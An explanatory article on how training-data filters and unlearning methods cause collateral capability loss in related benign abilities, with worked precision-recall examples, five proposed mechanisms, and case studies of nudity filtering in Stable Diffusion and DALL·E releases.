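# Collateral Capability Loss When Training-Data Filters Remove a Concept Entangled with Benign Ones

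## What a training-data filter does and how collateral loss is measured

A training-data filter is a rule or classifier that removes unwanted material from the data before a developer trains an AI model on it. The aim is to keep the model from ever learning the unwanted content. Filtering sometimes also makes the model worse at something harmless and closely related, a side effect called collateral capability loss. For example, Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training images for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company then loosened the filter and, in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), reported better anatomy and hands. The same problem could arise in language models if a developer removes texts about biological weapons but still wants the model to pass a school biology exam.

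### How a filter works

Pretraining is the first stage in building such a model. A language model processes billions of tokens (words and word pieces), and training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, to improve its prediction of each next token. Image generators are trained similarly on millions of captioned pictures. The model's loss is its average prediction error, so lower is better. Developers don't choose each thing the model learns, so at this stage they influence what it learns mainly through the data.

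No team can read that much data by hand, so the filter has to run automatically. The crudest kind is a list of words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted language models without knowledge that bears on biological weapons, so they used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strict version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version, used only in the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them and reduced removals in that phase from 9.4% of documents to 5.0%.

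A classifier here is a smaller model that scores how likely an example is to be the unwanted kind. The developer sets a threshold and removes everything that scores above it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this at the AI company Anthropic for documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Precision and recall measure how well a filter performs at a given threshold. Precision is the share of removed documents that are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter removes. Suppose a hypothetical corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are unwanted. At a threshold of 0.9, the filter removes 8,000 documents, 7,200 of them unwanted, so precision is 90% and recall is 72%. At 0.5, it removes 20,000 documents, 9,800 of them unwanted, so precision falls to 49% and recall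 rises to 98%. The lower threshold removes 2,600 more unwanted documents, but also 9,400 more benign ones.

The filter now wrongly removes 10,200 documents, about 1% of the harmless corpus. A classifier's errors fall on documents that resemble the unwanted ones, so the loss can be much larger within one subject. If the corpus has only 30,000 documents on a closely related harmless subject, and all the errors fall there, that subject loses about a third of its material. This is over-removal, one of several separate causes of collateral loss.

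Developers often accept collateral loss knowingly. When OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2, it set the threshold to favour recall, reasoning that it could train the model further later but could hardly make it forget. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filters removed about 5% of the data, most of which broke no rule. They also cut captions containing "woman" by 14% and captions containing "man" by 6%. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company used looser broad filters for the successor model and narrower ones for the worst categories, which let it keep more data and reduced the bias against pictures of women.

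Precision and recall also depend on the labelled examples used to measure them. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on harmful and harmless documents that a language model had written. The best classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96. Yet when they added it to their filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of the weapons than a model trained without a filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

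A filter can also act on individual words instead of whole documents. If a web page about genetically modified sweet potatoes contains one phrase about hepatitis B, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page, while a token filter can filter out only the medical words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested token filtering on medical knowledge. The developer can either leave the filtered words in the text but turn off learning from them, so that the surrounding sentence still makes sense, or replace them with a blank marker.

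### Other ways to get rid of an ability

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer trains it further, typically to raise its error on the unwanted material while holding its error on everything else steady. For image generators, unlearning is usually called concept erasure, and some erasure methods leave the weights alone and act only while the model is producing a picture. Researchers disagree about what counts as success. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) uses a perfectly filtered model, one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, as its gold standard. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, aim for the lowest possible performance on the unwanted material, which may well be lower than that of a model that had never seen it.

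Suppression at use blocks a model from expressing an ability without removing it. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs with a classifier, or use a guidance method to steer an image generator away from nudity during generation. Suppression affects harmless uses differently from filtering, because a model that refuses a nurse's question about overdoses may still be able to answer it. Rathi and Radford point out that a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the blocked ability back.

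### What counts as a collateral loss

Measuring any of this takes some vocabulary. The target is the concept or subject that the developer wants the model not to have; many papers call the examples of it the "forget set". A neighbour is a harmless concept or ability close to the target, as anatomy is to nudity. An unrelated control is an ability far away from it, such as writing code. The collateral loss on an ability is then a simple difference:

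collateral loss = score without the intervention − score with the intervention

The control distinguishes local damage from general damage. If a language model loses ten points on both biology and law, something has gone wrong with the whole training run, but a loss of ten on biology and none on law suggests the filter's subject matter is the cause. Chen and colleagues used harmless chemistry and biology questions as the neighbour, and prose, code and mathematics as more distant controls.

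Raw differences in accuracy can mislead on multiple-choice tests, because guessing alone earns points. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the filtered model's margin over chance by the unfiltered model's margin. On their weapons questions, which had four answer choices, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since chance is 25%, the margin shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, a fall of one third. The same calculation applies to neighbours. A small model that scores 30% on a four-choice anatomy test can lose only five points before it is guessing, so a finding of "no large drop" would be almost no evidence that the filter had spared anatomy. Rathi and Radford had a similar problem with their smaller models, which were too weak, even unfiltered, for question-answering tests to show whether the filter had any effect.

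Whether a loss is collateral depends on where the developer draws the line around the target. Rathi and Radford set out to remove medicine and counted anatomy and virology as part of it, with biology as the neighbour. A lower anatomy score is a success for them, but worse anatomy would be damage for the maker of an image generator who filters out nudity. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because both overlap heavily with the dangerous knowledge they were removing, and kept only school and college biology. That choice is reasonable, but it means the test doesn't measure losses in the subjects closest to the target, which are the most exposed. A vaccine researcher might draw the line elsewhere. There is no neutral way to draw it for knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, so any claim that a filter "did no harm to benign abilities"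 depends on which abilities the developer counted as benign.

### The model to compare with

A filtered model should be compared with a model trained on unfiltered data with the same architecture, settings and amount of training. Comparing two released products gives much weaker evidence. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a looser filter than 2.0, but it also had more data and more training, and both used a different text encoder (the part that turns the user's words into numbers) from version 1. Any of these differences could have changed how the model draws hands.

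For a clean comparison, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained one image model several times with identical settings and the same random seed, varying only the training data. OpenAI made a smaller comparison of this kind in 2022 with two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The filter had a side effect that OpenAI had not expected. When prompted with "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew mostly men and the filtered copy drew almost exclusively men.

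A filter shrinks the data, so if the filtered model trains on less text than its unfiltered twin, part of any loss comes from the shortage. O'Brien and colleagues let their filtered models repeat a little of the remaining text until both sides had trained on 550 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool, so that both data sets ended up the same size. The choice of replacement text also affects the result. For their milder filter, O'Brien and colleagues added documents that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. This may well reduce the loss on neighbouring concepts. The experiment then measures the combined effect of the filter and the added documents, and a developer who copies only the filter could see a larger loss.

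The natural baseline for unlearning is the model before erasure. A model retrained without the target data is a useful second baseline. If the retrained model is also worse at the neighbouring concept, some of the loss comes from the missing data, and a better erasure method would not necessarily recover it.

### Why averages hide local damage

Collateral loss is easy to miss in an average score because the neighbour it affects is usually a small part of what a model can do. For example, if a model scores 70% in each of 50 subjects and filtering lowers only its anatomy score, to 40%, its average falls to 69.4%. Most readers would dismiss that 0.6-point drop as noise, even though the model would be much less useful to a medical student studying anatomy.

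Cheng and colleagues saw something close to this when they used ten different methods to erase "aquarium fish" from an image classifier. One existing method, DELETE, removed the target almost completely. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 82.1% on the 95 categories outside the fish group, but from 80% to 2.8% on the four other kinds of fish. Averaged over all 99 remaining categories, accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, a visible drop that greatly understates the loss on the other fish. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues split the retained material into "adjacent" and "remote" parts and report each separately.

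Many studies of image filters do not separately measure the benign abilities that filtering might damage. *No Safe Dose* uses three typical quality measures, which compare the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, check how well pictures match their captions, and predict which pictures people would prefer. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss from filtering on these measures. Their controlled design makes this good evidence about general quality, but it is poor evidence about depictions of bodies, since none of the three measures scores bodies separately.

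Splitting the results also makes each score less precise. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points from the choice of questions alone. The collapse in the fish example would stand out on any test, but a true loss of three or four points in one small neighbour would not, and a study that reports no significant drop there may have used too few questions to detect one.

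### Two meanings of entanglement

Researchers often explain collateral loss by saying that target and neighbour are entangled. They mean two different things by it.

Entanglement in the data means that the filtered concept and a benign one share training examples. A photograph from a life-drawing class shows both nudity and anatomy, so a filter that removes it for nudity also removes an example of anatomy. This overlap can be estimated from the corpus before training starts. For example, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites a vocabulary overlap between harmful and harmless texts of 20.8% for single words and 5.5% for word pairs in biology, and 27.5% and 12.3% in computer security.

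A concept targeted by a filter and a benign concept are entangled in a model when they share internal features, the patterns of activity with which the network processes its input. Only a trained model has these features. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) measured entanglement by running biology articles and other articles through a language model, recording the activity in its last layer as one point per text, and computing how far apart the two sets of points were.

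The same overlap in text can produce different amounts of overlap inside a model. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same Wikipedia articles, changing only the training procedure, and biology ended up much better separated from the rest in some models than in others. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* treats shared vocabulary as a sign that harmful and harmless texts activate the same regions of the network, which is plausible but not certain.

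Unlearning changes a network that has already learned its features, so entanglement inside the model is the direct risk to neighbouring concepts. A filter acts before training, so the harm to a neighbouring concept depends first on the examples it shares with the target. Entanglement inside the model can still matter for a filter, though less directly, if the features the model would have learned from the removed material would also have helped with the neighbouring concept.

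## Five ways that removing one concept can weaken another

A training-data filter that removes one concept can weaken another entangled with it through at least five mechanisms, and a remedy for one mechanism may do nothing about the others. The last column of the table gives the effect of switching to a perfect classifier, one that flags every example containing the target concept and nothing else.

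| Cause | What goes wrong | Remedy | With a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-removal | The filter deletes harmless look-alikes | A better classifier | Disappears |
| Shared examples | Correctly deleted items also taught harmless things | Finer removal, or more benign data | Remains |
| Lost transfer | The neighbour relied on features learned from the target | Benign data that teaches the same features | Remains |
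| Lost contrast | The model cannot recognise what it never encountered | Labelled examples of the target | Remains |
| Shifted proportions | Some groups or topics become rarer in the remaining data | Reweighting | Shrinks |

### Over-removal

In a hypothetical collection of 100 million images, 2 million show nudity, 20 million show clothed people and 78 million show no people. A nudity filter removes 95% of the images with nudity, 30% of those with clothed people and 0.1% of those with no people.

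| Images (millions) | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude people | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Clothed people | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| No people | 78 | 0.078 | 77.922 |
| Total | 100 | 7.978 | 92.022 |

The filter's recall is 95%, but its precision is 1.9 ÷ 7.978, or about 24%, so roughly three out of four deleted images are harmless. Images of people fall from 22% of the collection to about 15%. Because the filter keeps 94% of all harmless images, a developer who checked only that figure would see little wrong.

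A filter's errors also cluster on benign examples that resemble its target. If the 6 million deleted pictures of clothed people all come from 8 million showing swimmers, dancers and wrestlers, the model loses three-quarters of that group. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found errors of this kind when they ran Amazon's face detector over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The detector marked 32 false human faces in 50 pictures of gorillas, compared with one in 50 pictures of impalas. After human workers corrected the results, seven false faces remained in the gorilla pictures.

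If over-removal causes the losses, they should follow the classifier's mistakes. They should be largest for neighbours that resemble the target, and should shrink when the developer cuts false alarms without letting more of the target through. OpenAI improved DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual images in this way by tuning it, cleaning its training labels and adding pictures with only a small offensive area. The share of harmless images it wrongly flagged on one test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while its detection rate on pictures from early users rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. That classifier screened finished pictures, not training data, but the same work on a training filter would reduce over-removal.

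### Shared examples

Even if the filter in the invented collection removed only the 2 million nudes, the model would lose 2 million pictures of skin, muscles, shadows and poses. *Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that a photograph of a firearm also contains information about lighting, camera angle and how objects touch.

Filtering out a concept also removes examples of whatever often appears alongside it, even things that look nothing like it. In ImageNet, 17% of pictures contain a face, but the share is 48% for musical instruments and under 2% for birds. A filter that deleted every picture with a face and made no mistakes would remove almost half of the instrument pictures and hardly any of the bird pictures, so a better classifier couldn't prevent this loss.

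Finer removal could preserve more of what a picture teaches. Yang and colleagues blurred the faces and kept the rest of each picture. Across 15 networks, the share of test pictures for which the right label was among the top five guesses fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points. It fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks, where the blur covered part of the object. They blurred the test pictures too, so some of that drop comes from missing information in the test rather than worse learning. Finer removal doesn't work when the target and its benign neighbour occupy the same pixels. A nude figure is an extreme case, since no blur can hide the nudity and keep the anatomy. The developer would need other pictures that teach anatomy, such as medical drawings or pictures of swimmers.

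Text is easier to divide, and Rathi and Radford found that removing single words harmed a model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. They also note that the early language model GPT-2 learned basic French from short quotations in English pages. A model can evidently learn things from a page that have little to do with the page's main subject.

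Rajan and colleagues trained one image generator on all of ImageNet and another on only its 131 dog-related categories, treating the other 869 as if they were unsafe. When asked for dogs, the two models drew the right breed about equally often (82% and 80%), so the missing pictures had helped little with the dogs themselves. They had helped a good deal with everything around the dogs, because the restricted model was much worse at following the rest of the description, scoring 0.48 against 0.68. Its FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, was also worse, at 10.72 against 7.92.

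No ordinary safety filter removes 87% of categories. In a more realistic test on about 12 million captioned web images, Rajan and colleagues removed the 38% that contained restricted content, and the score for following detailed, harmless prompts fell from 84.2 to 79.3. Having less data may explain part of both drops, but it is unlikely to explain all of them, because the number of images can matter little when the remaining ones show similar content. When OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the DALL·E 2 data, human judges slightly preferred the model trained on the rest.

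For language models, data attribution gives a way to estimate which documents support which abilities. The exact method would be to retrain the model without a document and compare the results, which is far too expensive for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the outcome from the finished model:

influence of document x on answer f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is its loss on the document, and f is the log-probability it assigns to the answer. The symbol ∇ marks how L and f respond to small changes in the weights, and H describes the curvature of the training loss near those weights. The score is high when adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the document also makes the answer more likely.

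Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to rank 5 million documents for two models, with 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each. The answer to a factual question appeared in its 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there. The influential documents for these questions instead demonstrated a method, such as a formula for the slope of a line, and each contributed a little to many similar questions.

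This suggests that facts are more vulnerable to shared-example losses than methods are. If a harmless fact about vaccines appears on only a few pages, and those pages also discuss weapons, a filter working correctly could remove the fact entirely. A method for calculating concentrations would probably survive in thousands of other documents. These results are estimates from a sample of the training data, but Ruis and colleagues checked their estimation method in a smaller fine-tuning experiment. Removing the documents it ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

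### Lost transfer

A model can also get worse at a neighbouring concept even when the filter keeps every example of it. The model may learn a useful feature mainly from the target concept and reuse it elsewhere. Rajan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example of handwritten digits, in which 0 to 4 are safe and always thin, while 5 to 9 are unsafe and can be thin or thick. A filter that removes 5 to 9 keeps every picture of a 4 but removes every example of a thick stroke. The obvious remedy is to add some thick 4s.

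The researchers found a similar effect with materials such as bronze, which were common in the "unsafe" part of ImageNet and rare in the dog pictures. When asked to draw dogs made of these materials, the model trained on all the pictures scored 0.77 for getting both object and material right, and the model trained only on dogs scored 0.69. A third model was trained on all the pictures but kept the identities of unsafe objects in a separate part of the network, which the researchers then detached. It scored 0.74, recovering about three-fifths of the difference. This is good evidence for transfer, because the third model kept general features from the unsafe pictures after losing most of its ability to draw the unsafe objects.

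Removing simpler tasks from training data can in principle prevent a network from learning a harder one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks to tell whether the number of ones among 16 chosen digits was odd or even. When the training data also contained four simpler versions with four digits each, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task, compared with none of the 40 trained without them. The likely reason is that a network can solve the four small problems first and then combine the answers. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived", and the result has limited bearing on most safety filters, which remove advanced material and keep the basics. School biology, for example, doesn't build on weapons research. Filtering out nudity may be an exception, if a model learns the shape of clothed bodies partly from naked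 ones.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in image recognition for *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*. They trained 7,540 models on ImageNet, leaving out a random set of categories each time, and then adapted the models to other tasks. They kept the data for those later tasks complete, so any loss had to come from features the models had failed to learn earlier. They calculated a category's influence by subtracting the average performance of models trained without it from the average performance of models trained with it.

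The most helpful categories were usually close relatives of the later task. For a test that included frogs and horses, "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse" were among the most helpful, and removing such categories hurt performance far more than removing random ones. Less obviously, the starfish category helped with objects of a similar shape, and the rapeseed category helped with yellow-green pictures. Keeping only the categories that looked relevant cut accuracy on a test of telling cars apart from 39.6% to 21.7%, although the smaller amount of data presumably contributed. But accuracy on a test of ten common objects rose from 81.2% to 83.6% when Jain and colleagues removed the most harmful categories.

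The researchers removed ImageNet categories in groups because they expected removing a single one to matter little. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, so the others can make up for a missing one, but losing all of them might change what the model learns. This could be a problem for safety filtering, which aims to remove the whole group.

But later training on the neighbour can make up for much of the loss. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) pretrained models on pictures without people, then fine-tuned them to map the poses of human bodies. The score was 65.0 after pretraining on ordinary ImageNet, 64.8 on ImageNet with people removed, and 64.9 on a new collection without people. The models pretrained without people learned about them from labelled examples during fine-tuning. Asano and colleagues warn that their collection cannot teach a model about people by itself. An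 image generator that is never fine-tuned on people could do much worse.

The results were also less reassuring when the pretrained features were kept fixed. Removing pictures of people from ImageNet then cut scene recognition from 51.5% to 40.0% for a model pretrained with labels, perhaps because those pictures also show rooms and streets. A model pretrained without labels showed no drop (50.1% and 50.6%). The effect of removing the same pictures can therefore depend heavily on the training method.

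Features that are useful almost everywhere seem especially hard to lose. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads make B more likely after the next A. Repetitive code and markup sped up their development the most. Deleting up to 10% of the training samples, chosen for their high influence, delayed the heads' formation, while random deletion had almost no effect. The models eventually reached similar scores either way. The experiment used small models and deleted samples only around the time the heads normally form, but its results fit the other evidence. Lost transfer is a serious risk mainly when the target is one of the few sources of a feature and the neighbour has too little data of its own to make up for the loss.

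### Lost contrast

Some harmless abilities by definition require examples of the removed concept. To recognise insults, a model has to learn how they differ from ordinary speech, but a collection without insults contains only the ordinary speech. If this causes the capability loss, recognition should fall more than other abilities, even when the developer keeps every harmless document.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models on the same amount of clean text plus varying amounts of posts from the online forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the data. The models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan posts rose. Because every model had the same amount of clean text, a lack of it can't explain why the models with fewer 4chan posts did worse.

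Labelled examples could solve this problem, though more benign data wouldn't. A developer might show the model a modest number of toxic texts marked as toxic, or train a separate classifier to detect toxicity and leave the main model without that ability. Either remedy requires someone to keep examples of the filtered content. The first also gives the model some of what the filter was supposed to withhold, which may be acceptable for insults but not for weapons designs.

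A model that has lost a contrast can still learn to refuse requests. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical content removed still learned to refuse medical questions. Refusing a whole subject is probably easier than judging cases within it, since the model only has to recognize that a question is medical, not determine whether the advice would be dangerous.

### Shifted proportions

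In the invented collection, even a perfect filter would reduce the share of images that show people from 22% to 20.4%, because all nudes are pictures of people. The imperfect filter reduces it to 15%. A generator trained on the filtered collection may draw fewer people when the prompt leaves the choice open, though it may draw them just as well when asked. Shifted proportions should therefore change what the model does by default more than what it can do.

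This probably explains much of why OpenAI's filtered model drew almost only men for "a ceo". OpenAI suggested two reasons for the imbalance. The classifier may have been biased, which a perfect classifier would fix, but the original data may also have shown women more often in sexual contexts, which it would not fix.

The company's remedy was reweighting. In its simplified example, a collection starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting each dog picture twice during training restores the balance. To apply this to real pictures without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each picture the weight

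weight = P(unfiltered | picture) ÷ P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple because it wanted to find broad kinds of picture that had become rarer, and a powerful classifier might have learned to copy the filter exactly.

The new weights reduced the changes in how often "man" and "woman" appeared in captions to about 1% in either direction. Further training with those weights also made the filtered model behave much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts. Since the weights added no new pictures, this improvement is strong evidence that proportions caused much of this bias.

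In the invented collection, weighting each remaining picture of a clothed person by about 1.43 would restore the balance between those pictures and pictures without people, but it would not bring back any pose that appeared only in the 6 million deleted pictures. If a neighbouring concept stays weak after reweighting, the cause is more likely missing content than a reduced share of the data.

Separating proportions from lost transfer takes a more careful experiment. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) ran one for computer code in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They trained one set of models on a fixed total of 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less ordinary text. For another set, they kept ordinary text at 132 billion tokens, added code on top, and compared the results with text-only models trained on the same total number of tokens. An effect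 that appears in both sets is better evidence that code itself teaches something useful than an effect that appears only in the first, which could come from the loss of ordinary text.

More code in the training data improved arithmetic and tasks with formally structured answers, but could harm grammar tasks and world knowledge. The arithmetic gain fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that code was overrepresented among the documents that most influenced mathematical answers. A developer who filtered out code and replaced it with ordinary text might therefore weaken a model's arithmetic and improve its factual knowledge.

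### A sixth cause: damaging features the model has already learned

Editing a trained model can damage related concepts in a way that filtering its training data can't, because the edit may change features the model already uses to represent them. Networks often represent more features than they can keep fully separate, as Li and colleagues illustrate with a toy model, so an edit aimed at one feature can disturb others.

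Michaud and colleagues saw this problem when they trained networks on two groups of tasks, then tried to keep only one group by deleting the neurons that mattered least to it. Performance on the tasks they wanted to keep often dropped quickly, and a little more training could also bring back some of the unwanted skill. The overlap varied with the random starting point of training. Additional training that pushed the network to use fewer neurons separated the skills much better.

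A model trained from scratch on filtered data can avoid this damage because it has no target features to cut out, and its other features develop together from the remaining data. It can still lack information for any of the reasons above. The filtered knowledge also seems to be absent rather than hidden, because O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) of further training on dangerous material.

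Rajan and colleagues compared a generator edited to keep only dogs with one trained only on dogs. The first had been trained on all of ImageNet, and they used an editing method called UCE to remove everything except dogs. Its FID on dogs worsened from 7.92 to 12.43, while the model trained only on dogs reached 10.72. The edited model was also worse at following descriptions, scoring 0.31 against 0.48.

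Some edits do less harm. Another method, SPEED, kept accuracy on dog breeds at 82%, the same as before the edit, but the model still drew the unwanted objects 24% of the time. Rajan and colleagues also rebuilt part of a trained generator so that they could detach the unsafe objects, then retrained it. That version drew the right dog breed 86% of the time and almost never drew the unwanted objects. An edit can avoid most of the damage if enough retraining follows, but in this case the retraining repeated the full training procedure on all the original data.

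## Image generators released after nudity filtering

Most of the public argument about nudity filters concerns released image generators. These models provide only observational evidence, because the companies changed several things at once between versions, and users who blamed the filter for a badly drawn body could not retrain the model without it. The releases can still show which subjects got worse and what developers found when they looked for the cause.

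### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after filtering nudity from its training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the filter was meant to protect children. Anyone can run an open model at home, and a model that has learned to draw both children and pornography can combine them. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported that Mostaque wrote to users, "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW."

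The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of over five billion captioned web images. LAION, which assembled it, also supplies a detector that scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1 and calls it "conservative". At that threshold, the filter dropped many pictures that the detector rated as probably harmless. If the scores were accurate probabilities, 85 of every 100 pictures that scored 0.15 would have been harmless. A nudity detector presumably gives such scores to sunbathers and wrestlers far more often than to landscapes, so most of the pictures removed by mistake would show people.

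The nudity filter seems to have made Stability AI's model worse at generating people. The company wrote that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". It also said that the new data had greatly improved images of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. A loss confined to people is better explained by the filter than by a general training failure.

For version 2.1, the company raised the threshold to 0.98, which removes only the pictures that the detector rates as almost certainly unsafe. It did not start again from scratch. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* sets out the training history of the basic version:

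| Version | Picture size (pixels) | Training steps | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, first stage | 256 × 256 | 550,000 | 0.1 |
| 2.0, second stage | 512 × 512 | 850,000 | 0.1 |
| 2.1 | 512 × 512 | 220,000 | 0.98 |

The repair took about 16% more training. If the company is right that anatomy and hands improved, this fairly short period with more pictures of people made up for at least some of what the model had missed because of the strict filter.

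The case supports over-removal as the explanation. Stability AI said the looser filter still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives. But the pictures that scored between 0.1 and 0.98 must have included some real nudity as well as swimmers. Some of the improvement could have come from the nudes, in which case even a perfect classifier would have weakened the model. Finding out would require labeling a sample of the readmitted pictures, and the company's announcement includes no such count.

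Stability AI listed three differences between 2.0 and 2.1: more data, more training and a less restrictive filter. The additional data may largely be a result of the looser filter, since the model card describes 2.1 as using the same dataset at a higher threshold. The extra training is a confound, but the higher-resolution version of 2.1 included a partial control, because it trained for 55,000 more steps at the old threshold before its 155,000 steps at the new one. Comparing images from the end of each stage would have helped to separate the effect of the filter from that of further training, but neither the announcement nor the model card reports such a comparison.

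The new text encoder complicates the comparison between version 1 and 2.0. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced that OpenCLIP had replaced the OpenAI encoder used in version 1. This change could explain why people looked worse in 2.0 than in version 1, but not why they looked better in 2.1, which kept OpenCLIP. When prompts naming the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski stopped working, many users assumed, wrongly by Mostaque's account, that the company had deleted artists' work from the data. He said that OpenAI's encoder had learned many more artists and celebrities than LAION's. To a user, a model's inability to draw something looks much like a failure to interpret the prompt. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, also attributed the artist change to the encoder, and the nudity change to the data.

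Users also changed how they wrote prompts. Within days of the 2.0 release, they were getting better results as they learned new wording, including "negative prompts" that list unwanted features such as extra fingers. The model card's warning that faces and people "may not be generated properly" also doesn't help in judging the filter, because the card for 2.1 repeats it word for word.

The most likely explanation for most of version 2.0's trouble with people is still that the filter removed too many images of them. The developer had access to the data, said that images of people were missing, and changed the filter in response. However, nobody has published a figure for how large the loss was, and only the developer, which had a commercial interest in the product, has reported an improvement.

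### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a two-billion-parameter model, on June 12, 2024. The company's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* advertised success with hands and faces, which it credited to an improved image encoder. Users disagreed almost at once, and PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* collected their pictures, including contorted bodies from requests as simple as a person napping in a living room. One user reported getting about one decent image in 20. The model was good at rendering written words, so the failure was not general.

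Many users blamed the nudity filter, as did Justin Maier, the head of Civitai, a site where people share modified versions of Stable Diffusion. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reports that Maier had made the same complaint about an earlier model, SDXL, arguing that leaving penises out of the training data made fingers "look funny". Maier has seen many models, but he offered no experimental evidence, and Civitai has a stake in whether he is right because it hosts adult content. The reporter did not know whether the theory was right, and Stability AI did not answer their questions.

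*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the research paper behind the series, states that the company used nudity detectors to remove explicit images and also removed near-duplicates and images with low predicted aesthetic scores. According to Stability AI's model card, pretraining used a billion images, followed by 30 million chosen for their looks and three million used to teach the model people's preferences. The company's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* FAQ says that it had also built in safeguards and trained the model to resist attempts to produce unsafe content. Several of these steps, besides the nudity filter, could have made the model worse at drawing bodies.

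A few weeks later, Stability AI said in its *License Update* that the problems mainly concerned body poses and words that were "too rarely seen in the training set". This suggests that the cause was missing data rather than the built-in safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the poses were rare. A nudity detector could easily have mistaken a picture of a person stretched out on a bed or a beach for pornography, an aesthetic filter might have discarded casual snapshots of people asleep on sofas, or such pictures may have been scarce from the start. Counting people in each pose before and after every filter would show which of these happened, but the company published no such counts.

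Some users told 404 Media that their pictures improved when they put adult terms in the negative prompt. Missing data alone doesn't easily explain this, because a negative prompt should not supply a pose the model never learned. Perhaps the safety training had tied ordinary poses to forbidden ones, so that steering away from nudity also steered away from the damage. This is speculation based on anecdotes, and nobody seems to have counted how often the trick worked.

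Stability AI's next release does not settle whether nudity filtering caused the earlier model's anatomical errors. *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, from October 2024, acknowledged that the earlier model had fallen short of the company's standards. It described a more stable training process and, for the new Medium model, changes to the architecture and training methods. It did not mention any change to the nudity filter, and a model card on Replicate's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium* page confirms that the company still trained on filtered data. Another copy of the card, on PromptHero's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium* page, recommends Skip Layer Guidance for more coherent anatomy. This technique steers each picture away from what the network would produce with some of its layers skipped. It adds no training pictures, so at least some anatomical errors must come from how the model uses what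 it has learned.

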